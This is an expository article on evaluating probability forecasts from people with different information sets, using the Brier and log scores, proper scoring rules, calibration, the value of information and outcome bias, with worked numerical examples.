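# Scoring forecasts made by people with different information

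## Probabilities, information and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a score from that number and the outcome, so that forecasters can learn how well they are doing and other people can compare them. Meteorologists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, and statisticians, economists and psychologists have since adopted it. The theory is easiest to follow when all the forecasters have seen the same evidence. Often they have seen different evidence, and a score may then reflect what a forecaster knew as much as how well they reasoned.

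Suppose an event happens in one case out of five. An outsider knows only this and says 20%. An insider has also seen the result of a private test, which comes back positive a quarter of the time. The event follows 65% of positive results and 5% of negative ones. On this occasion the test is positive, the insider says 65%, and the event happens. People look back and conclude that the outsider was wrong.

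Experts faced a similar complaint after the 2016 US presidential election, when people called them wrong for having given Donald Trump a 10% or 20% chance. In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, the journalist Dan Gardner calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". He argues that the result doesn't settle whether the experts were wrong, though the smaller the probability they gave, the more likely it was to be off. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, attribute the complaint to a misunderstanding of uncertainty: if "unlikely" means 20%, unlikely things happen one time in five. Strictly, a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, as *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology points out. So the outcome alone does not show that the outsider made a mistake. That depends on what the 20% was meant to estimate.

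### What a forecast is relative to

Someone shuffles a standard 52-card pack and lays one card face down. Ben hasn't seen its face, so he puts the probability that it is a heart at 13/52, or 25%. Ana glimpsed red as the card went down, so she puts it at 13/26, or 50%. Both are right. The card already is or isn't a heart, and each probability describes how strongly that person's evidence supports its being one. Ben's 25% would still be correct if the card turned out to be a heart, and 50% would have been a mistake for him whatever the card was, because he hadn't seen the red.

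Everything that a forecaster knows when making the forecast is the forecaster's information set. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, represent it mathematically as a σ-algebra, which for present purposes is a list of the yes-or-no questions that the forecaster can already answer. "Is it red?" is on Ana's list and not on Ben's. The ideal forecast, in the definition that Fissler and Holzmann (2022), in *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts*, give, is the conditional distribution of the outcome given the information set. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this comes down to one number:

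$$p^* = P(\text{event} \mid \text{information}).$$

Ana knows everything Ben knows and more, so their information sets are nested. This makes Ana the insider and Ben the outsider. Information sets aren't always nested. If a third player had noticed only that the card was a king, queen or jack, that player and Ana would each know something the other didn't.

Statisticians use the word "ideal" in two ways. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, reserve it for a forecaster whose distribution matches the one that nature draws from. Here, a forecast is ideal relative to an information set, so even a poorly informed person can issue one. Both forecasters in the test-result example do so. They agree about how the world works, and the insider's two possible forecasts average out to the outsider's: 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20. *Forecastability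 as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) also works relative to an information set, and each choice of set has its own limit on how well anyone can forecast.

In a card game, everybody can compute the conditional probability because everybody agrees on what is in the pack. An election has no such agreed basis for the calculation, so two careful people with identical evidence may still come to different numbers. For a related reason, Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, object to calling a forecaster's probability "the true probability" of an event, because it expresses a belief and another forecaster may hold a different one. The ideal forecast remains the right standard, but outside games of chance people usually have to estimate it.

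### The Brier score and the log score

Write $p$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. When the event happens, the outsider's 20% forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and the insider's 65% forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

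The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is $p$ if the event occurs and $1 - p$ if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 2, the outsider gets log₂ 0.20 = −2.32 and the insider gets log₂ 0.65 = −0.62. Higher is better here, and 0 is perfect. The gap is 1.70 bits, and each bit is a factor of two in the probability given to the outcome. The insider gave it 3.25 times as much probability as the outsider, and 2 to the power 1.70 is about 3.25. Many authors put a minus sign in front of the logarithm so that lower is better, as with the Brier score, but this doesn't change how forecasters compare.

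| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| Insider after a positive test, 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | −0.62 | −1.51 |
| Insider after a negative test, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −4.32 | −0.07 |

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because existing grading schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" instead of studying the weather. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the log score back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good.

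The two scores differ most near the extremes. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −6.64 and −9.97, and a person who had said 0% would get minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, uses the Brier score, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the log score. They also warn that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means deciding which errors matter.

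### Why honest reporting is best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra are enough. Suppose someone believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $p$. By their own lights, the event happens with probability $q$ and costs them $(1-p)^2$; otherwise it costs them $p^2$. The expected score is

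$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$. The other term is a square, so it is smallest, at zero, when $p = q$. Reporting a probability higher or lower than the forecaster believes therefore makes the expected score worse.

Absolute error, $|p - y|$, looks like an equally sensible rule. It also measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, and it skips the squaring. But its expected value is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)p$, which is a straight line in $p$, and a straight line is lowest at one of its ends. Here is what someone who believes 20% can expect from various reports:

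| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 65% | 0.3625 | 0.59 |

Under absolute error, this forecaster should say 0%. An insider who believes 65% should say 100%, which lowers the expected error from 0.455 to 0.35. Only somebody who believes exactly 50% has nothing to gain by exaggerating. A rule that scores forecasters by the probability they placed on the actual outcome also rewards exaggeration, since that score is one minus the absolute error. Zhang and Ding use this rule as a classroom exercise in *Scoring Rules*, where a student who thinks snow is 60% likely does best to bet 100%.

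They also show where the two standard scores come from. Let $f(x)$ be the points for having put probability $x$ on the outcome that occurred. Someone who believes $p$ and reports $x$ expects $p f(x) + (1-p) f(1-x)$ points, and for honesty to be optimal the derivative of this must vanish at $x = p$. That gives the condition

$$p f'(p) = (1-p) f'(1-p).$$

Infinitely many functions satisfy this equation. One has $f'(p) = 1-p$, which makes both sides equal to $p(1-p)$ and integrates to a quadratic rule, the Brier score apart from sign and scale. Another has $f'(p) = 1/p$, which makes both sides equal to 1 and integrates to the logarithm.

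Most people informally use a cruder method than any of these, checking only which side of 50% the forecast was on. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a paper on how well language models forecast, gives an example of what this misses. In it, an event has a 60% chance, and Alice says 60% while Bob says 100%. Both count as having predicted "yes", so each is right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40. In Gneiting and Raftery's classification, counting hits is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score but so does every other number on the same side of 50%. Calling the outsider wrong for having said 20% applies this score to a single forecast.

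It is also easy to make a proper score improper by accident. Meteorologists often restate a Brier score as a skill score, the percentage improvement over a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such ratios are generally improper, although with the Brier version, the gain from misreporting one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

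So far $q$ has been a belief, which may not fit the evidence. A person with only the outsider's evidence who sincerely believes 65% will expect to do best by reporting 65%, and no scoring rule can correct that belief beforehand. But the same algebra applies wherever $q$ comes from. If $q$ is the ideal forecast, the expected score, now taken over what actually tends to happen given the evidence, is lowest when the report equals the ideal forecast. Holzmann and Eulert prove for strictly proper rules in general that the ideal forecast has the best expected score among all forecasts that use a given information set. Waghmare and Ziegel give the result in both directions, so a rule for which it failed would not be proper.

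The term $(p-q)^2$ in the Brier formula is therefore the penalty for misreading the evidence. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even if the forecaster reads the evidence perfectly, and for the outsider it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. More information can reduce this term on average.

These guarantees concern the expected score, which is the average over the outcomes that could have occurred. The realised score is what a forecaster receives after one outcome. The outsider's expected score is 0.16, but the realised score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over ten such forecasts, the average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04)/10 = 0.16 if two of the events happen and 0.22 if three do, although the forecasts are equally good in both cases. A bluffer who knows no more than the outsider but says 65% has a far worse expected score, 0.3625. Yet if the event happens, the bluffer receives 0.1225, the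 same score as the insider who saw the test.

### Calibration and resolution

When someone has made many forecasts, we can check their calibration as well as their average score. According to *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025), a forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 100p percent of the cases where they forecast a probability of p. If it rains on 20 of the 100 days for which someone forecast a 20% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated, but if it rains on 40, they were too low.

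Resolution is how far the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. In 400 repetitions of the test-result example, with frequencies exactly as expected, the outsider says 20% every time, and the event happens 80 times. The insider says 65% in 100 cases, and the event happens in 65 of them. In the other 300 cases the insider says 5%, and the event happens in 15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the insider has sorted the cases into a group where the event is common and a group where it is rare.

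A forecaster can also have resolution without calibration. Brier's paper includes a record of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when it was 80% or more, it rained 50% of the time. These forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Brier advised adjusting the probability scale. He added that matching the observed frequencies would not by itself make forecasts useful, because it also matters how often they come near 0 or 1.

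Gneiting and colleagues made that point with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity. One simulated meteorologist knew the current state of the atmosphere, and a second ignored it and issued the long-run climate distribution every time. Both passed the standard calibration check. They differed in sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distributions, because the informed meteorologist could commit to a narrower range. Better reasoning would not have helped the second meteorologist, who used only the climate record, just as it would not help the outsider, to whom all 400 cases look the same.

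## What extra information is worth on average

Before anyone runs the test, we can calculate how much seeing the result would improve the outsider's forecasts. We need to know only which forecasts the insider might give and how often each one occurs.

### The outsider's forecast as an average

Before the result comes in, the outsider can't tell whether the insider will say 65% or 5%. But the average of those two forecasts, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the outsider's 20%.

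In general, let $F$ be what the outsider knows and $G$ what the insider knows, with everything in $F$ also in $G$. Then

$$E\big[P(\text{event} \mid G) \,\big|\, F\big] = P(\text{event} \mid F).$$

Probability theorists call this the tower property. It implies that the outsider shouldn't expect the extra information to raise or lower the forecast on average. If the outsider expects the insider's forecast to average 30%, the outsider's own forecast should already be 30%.

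In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) applies the same property to someone about to consult an expert. At one extreme, a perfect forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, so a listener who starts at 20% must expect a 20% chance of hearing "100%". At the other, a useless forecaster repeats the listener's 20%. Other experts fall in between, and DeGroot concludes that the best ones are those whose forecasts the listener finds hardest to predict, since a listener who is fairly sure what an expert will say gains little by asking.

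### The gain under the Brier score

An ideal forecast of $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which for the outsider is 0.16. The insider expects 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 after a positive test and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 after a negative one. Averaged over the two results, this comes to

$$0.25 \times 0.2275 + 0.75 \times 0.0475 = 0.0925.$$

The test is therefore worth 0.16 − 0.0925 = 0.0675. This is also the variance of the insider's forecast, meaning its average squared distance from 20%:

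$$0.25 \times (0.65 - 0.20)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.05 - 0.20)^2 = 0.0675.$$

To see why the two numbers must agree, let $Q$ be the insider's forecast, which is random until the result comes in, and let $p$ be the outsider's. By the tower property, the average of $Q$ is $p$. The insider's expected score is $E[Q(1-Q)] = p - E[Q^2]$ and the outsider's is $p - p^2$. The difference is $E[Q^2] - p^2$, which is the variance of $Q$.

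The variance of a calibrated forecaster's predictions measures their resolution. It is zero for someone who says 20% every time and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a perfect forecaster, which is the most that any information about this event could be worth. The test provides about 42% of that.

### The gain under the log score

The expected log score of an ideal forecast $q$ is $q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, which is the negative of its entropy. The outsider expects a score of −0.72. The insider expects −0.93 after a positive test and −0.29 after a negative one, or −0.45 on average, so the test improves the expected score by about 0.27 bits.

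This gain is the mutual information between the test and the event. Writing $t$ for the test result and $y$ for the outcome, its formula is

$$I = \sum_{t,\,y} P(t,y)\, \log_2 \frac{P(t,y)}{P(t)\,P(y)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a result and an outcome occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For example, a positive test and the event occur together in 16.25% of cases, compared with 5% if they were unrelated. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, present mutual information as a distance between these two situations, which is zero when the test and the event are independent. In each case, the insider's log score minus the outsider's is $\log_2 P(y \mid t) - \log_2 P(y)$, which is the logarithm in the formula. Averaging this difference over all cases gives $I$.

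Here are the expected scores under both rules, separated by test result:

| | Positive test (25% of cases) | Negative test (75%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, Brier | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Insider, Brier | 0.2275 | 0.0475 | 0.0925 |
| Outsider, log | −1.62 | −0.42 | −0.72 |
| Insider, log | −0.93 | −0.29 | −0.45 |

After a positive test, the insider expects a worse score than the outsider expects overall, because the test moves the insider's forecast from 20% to 65%, which is closer to 50% and therefore less certain. The insider's score in these cases should be compared with the outsider's score in the same cases, which is much worse, rather than with the outsider's whole record. Three quarters of the Brier gain comes from the quarter of cases in which the test is positive.

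### Nested information and every proper rule

The insider scores better on average under both rules, and this holds for strictly proper rules in general. Holzmann and Eulert prove that if two forecasts are ideal and their information sets are nested, the better-informed forecast has an expected score at least as good as the other's. An insider can always ignore the extra information and give the outsider's forecast. The insider's ideal forecast has the best expected score of all the forecasts the insider could give, including that one.

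The two expected scores are equal only if the two forecasts always coincide. This requires the event to be independent of the insider's extra knowledge, given what the outsider knows. For example, if the outsider has read an opinion poll in full and the insider has read both the poll and a newspaper summary of it, the two should give the same forecast. The summary correlates with who wins the election, but it adds nothing to the poll.

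Holzmann and Eulert also show that extra information may not affect the score when forecasters give a single number instead of a whole distribution. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a quantity comes from a narrow bell curve or a wide one, both centred on zero. Someone who saw the coin knows much more about the likely range but gives the same median as someone who didn't, so a score for medians can't separate them the way a strictly proper score for the full distributions can.

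*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests the theory on simulated forecasts of how long something will take to happen. LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli and HighInfoHannah all give ideal forecasts from progressively larger information sets, while PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar have the same information as Hannah but misuse it. Two strictly proper rules put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy, as the theory predicts. A third rule, which isn't proper, gives PessimisticPenny the best score.

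The theorem has older roots in DeGroot and Fienberg's *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983), which considers two calibrated forecasters, A and B, who give daily probabilities of rain. In their terms, A is "at least as refined" as B if someone could imitate B by randomly scrambling A's forecasts while keeping the result calibrated. Anyone can imitate our outsider this way by replacing each of the insider's forecasts with 20%. Nobody can imitate the insider from the outsider's forecasts, because a constant 20% doesn't show which cases deserve 65%.

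DeGroot and Fienberg connect refinement with scoring through convex functions, whose graphs bend upwards. Take any strictly proper rule, written so that higher scores are better, and let $\varphi(q)$ be the expected score of an honest forecast of $q$. This function is always strictly convex, and the value of the insider's information is

$$E[\varphi(Q)] - \varphi(E[Q]).$$

For the Brier score, $\varphi(q) = -q(1-q)$ and the formula gives the variance. For the log score, $\varphi(q)$ is minus the entropy and the formula gives the mutual information. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average, so the gain cannot be negative. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends refinement to outcomes with any finite number of values. Holzmann and Eulert extend the condition for equality to quantities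 measured on a continuous scale.

Refinement is a version of an idea that the statistician David Blackwell developed for experiments. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he studied when one experiment is more informative than another. One criterion is that someone could statistically reproduce the second experiment's results by adding noise to the first's. Another is that the first experiment is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever their choices and preferences. The two criteria are equivalent. DeGroot concludes that if the forecasts of A and B are offered at the same price, you should choose the more refined one, whatever you want it for. Pruss (2025) reaches the same ordering by asking when one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule, and traces it to Blackwell's 1953 paper.

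This standard is so strict that in many pairs of forecasters, neither meets it relative to the other. Which of them is better informed then depends on what the forecast is for.

### When proper rules disagree

Holzmann and Eulert's theorem requires both that the forecasts are ideal and that the information sets are nested. It also implicitly assumes that the same probabilities describe the world for everyone, which Kong and Schoenebeck make explicit by giving all their forecasters a common prior. Without these assumptions, two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same two people in opposite orders, however many forecasts they make.

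Suppose a specialist hasn't seen the insider's test but has a different one, which rules the event out in 60% of cases. In the other 40%, the event has a 50% chance. The specialist therefore says 0% or 50%, and these forecasts again average 20%. Suppose a fourth person sees the insider's test but trusts it too much, saying 99% after a positive result and 1% after a negative one.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier | Expected log |
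|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% always | 0.16 | −0.72 |
| Insider | 65% or 5% | 0.0925 | −0.45 |
| Specialist | 50% or 0% | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Overconfident insider | 99% or 1% | 0.1226 | −0.84 |

The insider beats the specialist under the Brier score but loses under the log score. Both give ideal forecasts, but neither knows everything the other knows. The overconfident insider knows everything the outsider knows, so their information is nested, but the overconfident insider's forecasts of 99% and 1% aren't ideal. Under the Brier score, the test improves the average score by 0.0675 and misreading it worsens the score by 0.0301, so the overconfident insider beats the outsider. The log score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the outsider comes out ahead.

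The insider's test is better for some decisions and the specialist's for others. Suppose the event would cost someone £100, and they can buy complete protection beforehand for £3. Protection is worth buying whenever the probability is above 3%. The insider's forecast never goes below 5%, so someone who follows the insider always buys protection and pays £3. Someone who follows the specialist buys it only 40% of the time, spends £1.20 on average, and never suffers the loss. If protection costs £60 instead, it is worth buying only when the probability is above 60%. The specialist's forecast never goes above 50%, so the specialist's follower never buys it and loses £20 on average, just like a follower of the outsider. The insider's follower buys it after positive tests, and their average cost is £18.75.

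Every proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted average over such decision thresholds. According to Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold $t$ a weight of $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%. The specialist's ability to rule the event out counts for more under the log score because it matters most at very low thresholds.

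If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, the choice of scoring rule doesn't change who is ahead. Ziegel gives an example from forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts did better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold, so they were better for any user.

Patton (2019) proves in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper rules rank forecasters in the same order if the forecasters' information is nested, their models are correct, and they don't have to estimate the models' parameters from limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the order may depend on the rule. His results cover forecasts of averages and quantiles as well as of whole distributions.

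One of Patton's examples resembles the insider and the specialist. Two people forecast the average of a quantity. One sees a signal of small, regular moves up or down, and the other sees a signal of rare crises, which happen 5% of the time and lower the quantity a lot. Both use their signals perfectly. The crisis forecaster does better under loss functions that give more weight to errors at low values, and the other does better under those that give more weight to errors at high values. All of these loss functions reward an honest forecast of the average.

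Having more information can even be a disadvantage when a forecaster has to learn how to use it. In another of Patton's simulations, the next value of a series depends on the previous five. One forecaster knows this and uses the correct form of model, but has to estimate its coefficients from the last 100 observations. A second forecaster repeats the latest value and has a smaller average squared error, though some of the other loss functions reverse this ranking. The first forecaster has all the information the second one uses, so its larger squared error comes from error in estimating the coefficients.

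Patton also finds reversals in forecasts of US inflation. By squared error, Federal Reserve staff beat a panel of professional forecasters, who beat consumers in a survey. The rankings switch under loss functions that penalise either over-predictions or under-predictions more heavily. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) finds an exception to Patton's result for forecasts of how a whole divides into shares, under one geometric definition of the average. The exception disappears when there are only two categories, as with yes-or-no events.

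Rankings of real forecasters can change a great deal with the scoring rule. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Brier and log rankings. One person came third under the Brier score but last under the log score, having made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. With so few questions, some of the disagreement may be luck, and we can't tell from the data how much came from different information and how much from poor judgement.

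They also compared 624 people with the crowd's average forecast, on the questions each person had chosen to answer. The average beat 519 of them under the Brier score, but only 333 under another strictly proper rule, which penalizes low probabilities for events that happen. That second rule is rather extreme. It gives nearly the same score to any forecast between about 70% and 100%, and Merkle and Steyvers themselves call it "practically non-strict". Under rules that treat overestimates and underestimates alike, including the Brier and log scores, the average consistently beat just over 80% of people.

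Proper rules can agree on which forecaster is better even when neither forecaster's information includes the other's. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2018) show that one calibrated forecaster beats another under every proper rule for yes-or-no events exactly when the first one's forecasts are more spread out, meaning that every convex function has at least as high an average over them. A larger variance alone isn't enough. The insider's forecasts have a larger variance than the specialist's, 0.0675 against 0.06, but the insider still loses under the log score. The same theorem covers forecasts of the average of a numerical quantity. Suppose someone rolls four dice, and one person sees two of them while another sees one of the other two. The person who saw two dice will forecast the total better on average under any suitable rule.

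A forecaster with a worse expected score may still know something valuable. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who each say either 25% or 75%. Out of 16 cases, both say 25% in one, both say 75% in nine, and they differ in six. The event happens whenever they agree and never when they differ. Neither expert is especially informative alone, but anyone who hears both knows the outcome for certain. When two people have different information, choosing only the better scorer can therefore discard useful evidence.

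### Ignorance and error

In the test-result example, the outsider's expected Brier score is 0.0675 worse than the insider's. All of that difference comes from not having seen the test, because the outsider made the best forecast their evidence allowed.

Suppose a colleague of the insider sees every test result but ignores it and says 20% each time. The colleague makes the same forecasts as the outsider and gets the same scores. Yet the colleague has made a mistake, because the ideal forecast for someone who has seen the result is 65% or 5%. We can tell the two apart only by finding out what each of them knew.

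Recalibrating forecasts corrects only some mistakes. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the average score under any proper rule splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement. They point out that an onlooker who knows nothing about the weather can correct the first part by replacing each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened. An onlooker could change the overconfident insider's 99% to 65% and 1% to 5%, which would improve the expected Brier score from 0.1226 to 0.0925. The outsider's forecasts need no correction, since events given 20% happen 20% of the time. The colleague who ignores the test is also well calibrated, so good calibration rules out overconfidence but doesn't prove that somebody used all the evidence they had.

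Given the evidence the outsider had gathered, 20% was the right forecast. If the test result was public and easy to look up, it is fair to criticize the outsider for missing it, but that is a criticism of how they gathered evidence. If the test was private, the criticism doesn't apply.

DeGroot defines an expert as someone whose forecast you would adopt unchanged, which makes sense if you believe the expert knows everything relevant that you know and reasons from it as you would. If the outsider trusts the insider in this way and hears "65%", the outsider now has more information, and their ideal forecast becomes 65%. Staying at 20% would be an error that adds (0.20 − 0.65)² = 0.2025 to their expected Brier score.

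## What a single outcome can show

Suppose that the outsider has said 20%, the insider has said 65%, and the event happens. When people then call the outsider wrong, they may mean any of three things:

- The outsider got a worse score than the insider on this event.
- The outsider's own evidence did not support 20%.
- The outsider had poor information.

The outcome shows that the outsider got the worse score, and nothing we learn later can change that. But it doesn't show what evidence the outsider had, so we can't use it to judge whether that evidence supported 20%. We also can't use it to judge how poor the evidence was, because the average value of seeing the test is the same whether or not the event happens.

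### When the better forecaster gets the worse score

The test and the event can combine in four ways:

| Test result | Event | How often | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Happens | 16.25% | Insider |
| Positive | Doesn't happen | 8.75% | Outsider |
| Negative | Happens | 3.75% | Outsider |
| Negative | Doesn't happen | 71.25% | Insider |

The outsider beats the insider on 8.75% + 3.75% = 12.5% of events, even though the insider knows everything the outsider does. This figure is the same under every strictly proper scoring rule, because on a single yes-or-no event they all give the better score to whoever put more probability on what happened.

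People often ask who was right only after an event has happened, which leaves out the cases where it didn't. The event happens in 20% of all cases, and in 16.25% of all cases there is a positive test and then the event. So in about 81% of the cases where the event happens, the insider had forecast 65%, while the outsider had forecast 20% in every one. Someone who looks only at these cases would think the outsider was repeatedly much too low, even though both forecasters gave ideal forecasts throughout.

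Even the insider looks biased when forecasts are sorted by outcome. The insider's average forecast was 54% for the events that happened and 12% for those that didn't. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses Bayes' rule to explain why sorting this way makes good forecasts look bad. Tichy's example is a supermarket that predicts how many of each item it will sell. On any given day, some items don't sell. The forecasts for those items were all above zero and therefore too high, even if the supermarket had estimated each item's average sales perfectly. Tichy recommends sorting by forecast instead, as a calibration check does.

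If people check forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters have a reason to keep predicting disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem and simulated it. They generated 10,000 values of a quantity whose mean changed from case to case. A "perfect" forecaster knew the mean each time, an "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew the mean but always added 2.5 to it. Here are their mean squared errors, where lower is better:

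| Forecaster | All cases | Largest 5% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. The log score gives the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal happens when the quantity is hard to predict. When knowing the mean was enough to predict it closely, the perfect forecaster stayed ahead on the extreme cases too. The perfect forecaster also returned to first place when they used proper scoring rules designed to emphasise extreme values.

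The trick is even simpler with a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score whenever the event happens. But their average Brier score over all cases in the test-result example would be 0.80, five times as bad as the outsider's.

In 2011 Italy put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The next year a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. The courts couldn't tell from the earthquake alone whether the defendants had misjudged the risk, because that depended on what evidence the defendants had beforehand.

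### Why one outcome still counts for something

It doesn't follow that one outcome tells us nothing about whether a forecast was reasonable. Suppose someone says 8% and the event happens. A reviewer hasn't seen all of this person's evidence. Beforehand, the reviewer thought it 70% likely that the evidence supported 8% and 30% likely that it supported 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it supported 8% is now

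$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.08}{0.7 \times 0.08 + 0.3 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.056}{0.206} \approx 0.27.$$

The probability that it supported 50% has risen from 30% to 73%. The reviewer used to think the forecast was probably sound and now thinks it probably wasn't. If the event hadn't happened, the probability that the forecast was sound would have risen to 81%, and the probability that it supported 50% would have fallen to 19%.

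The event was 0.50/0.08 = 6.25 times as likely if the evidence supported 50% as if it supported 8%. This number is called the likelihood ratio. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) quotes Edwards's "Likelihood Axiom", according to which the ratio contains all the information that data provide about the relative merits of two hypotheses. Because the merits are relative, the outcome counts against 8% only in comparison with some other number, and the reviewer must have thought beforehand that the evidence might support that other number.

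This table shows how much depends on the reviewer's starting point. Each row gives the probability that the evidence supported 50% rather than 8%:

| Before the outcome | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 73% | 19% |
| 50% | 86% | 35% |

A reviewer who has checked the evidence and is certain that it supported a forecast of 8% learns nothing from the outcome about whether that forecast was justified. The same is true for anyone judging Ben's 25% forecast of a heart, since they can count the hearts in the pack.

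The distance between the two numbers also matters. If the reviewer's alternative had been 12% instead of 50%, the event would have raised the probability that the alternative was right only from 30% to 39%. A single outcome can therefore cast serious doubt on a forecast that was badly off, but it can hardly ever reveal a small error.

If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, that disproves the hypothesis that the evidence supported the forecast, however confident the reviewer was. The event could not happen under that hypothesis, so the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero. The same applies to a forecast of 100% when the event doesn't happen. Every other forecast gives the outcome some chance, so a reviewer who is confident enough in the reasoning can still accept it.

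In practice, though, a single outcome can discredit a very low forecast almost as thoroughly. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the evidence supported a forecast of 0.1% and 5% sure that it supported 50%. If the event happens, the reviewer's confidence in the 0.1% forecast should fall from 95% to about 4%. Gardner's remark that smaller probabilities were more likely to be off after Trump's election makes sense for this reason.

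### Outcome bias

The calculation is fair only if the reviewer's starting probabilities are the ones they held before learning the outcome. Reviewers often know the outcome before they start. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes an experiment in which Fischhoff told people how a story ended and asked what probability other people, who hadn't heard the ending, would give it. Their guesses were too high. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. If it moves our reviewer from 30% to 50% before the calculation begins, the reviewer will finish at 86% instead of 73%, because they will have counted the outcome twice.

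Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect people's judgements even when the probabilities are fixed. They accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. If we can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect that it was foreseeable. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has crashed may reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision. Our reviewer reasoned in this way. To isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey gave people everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome added no evidence about the decision.

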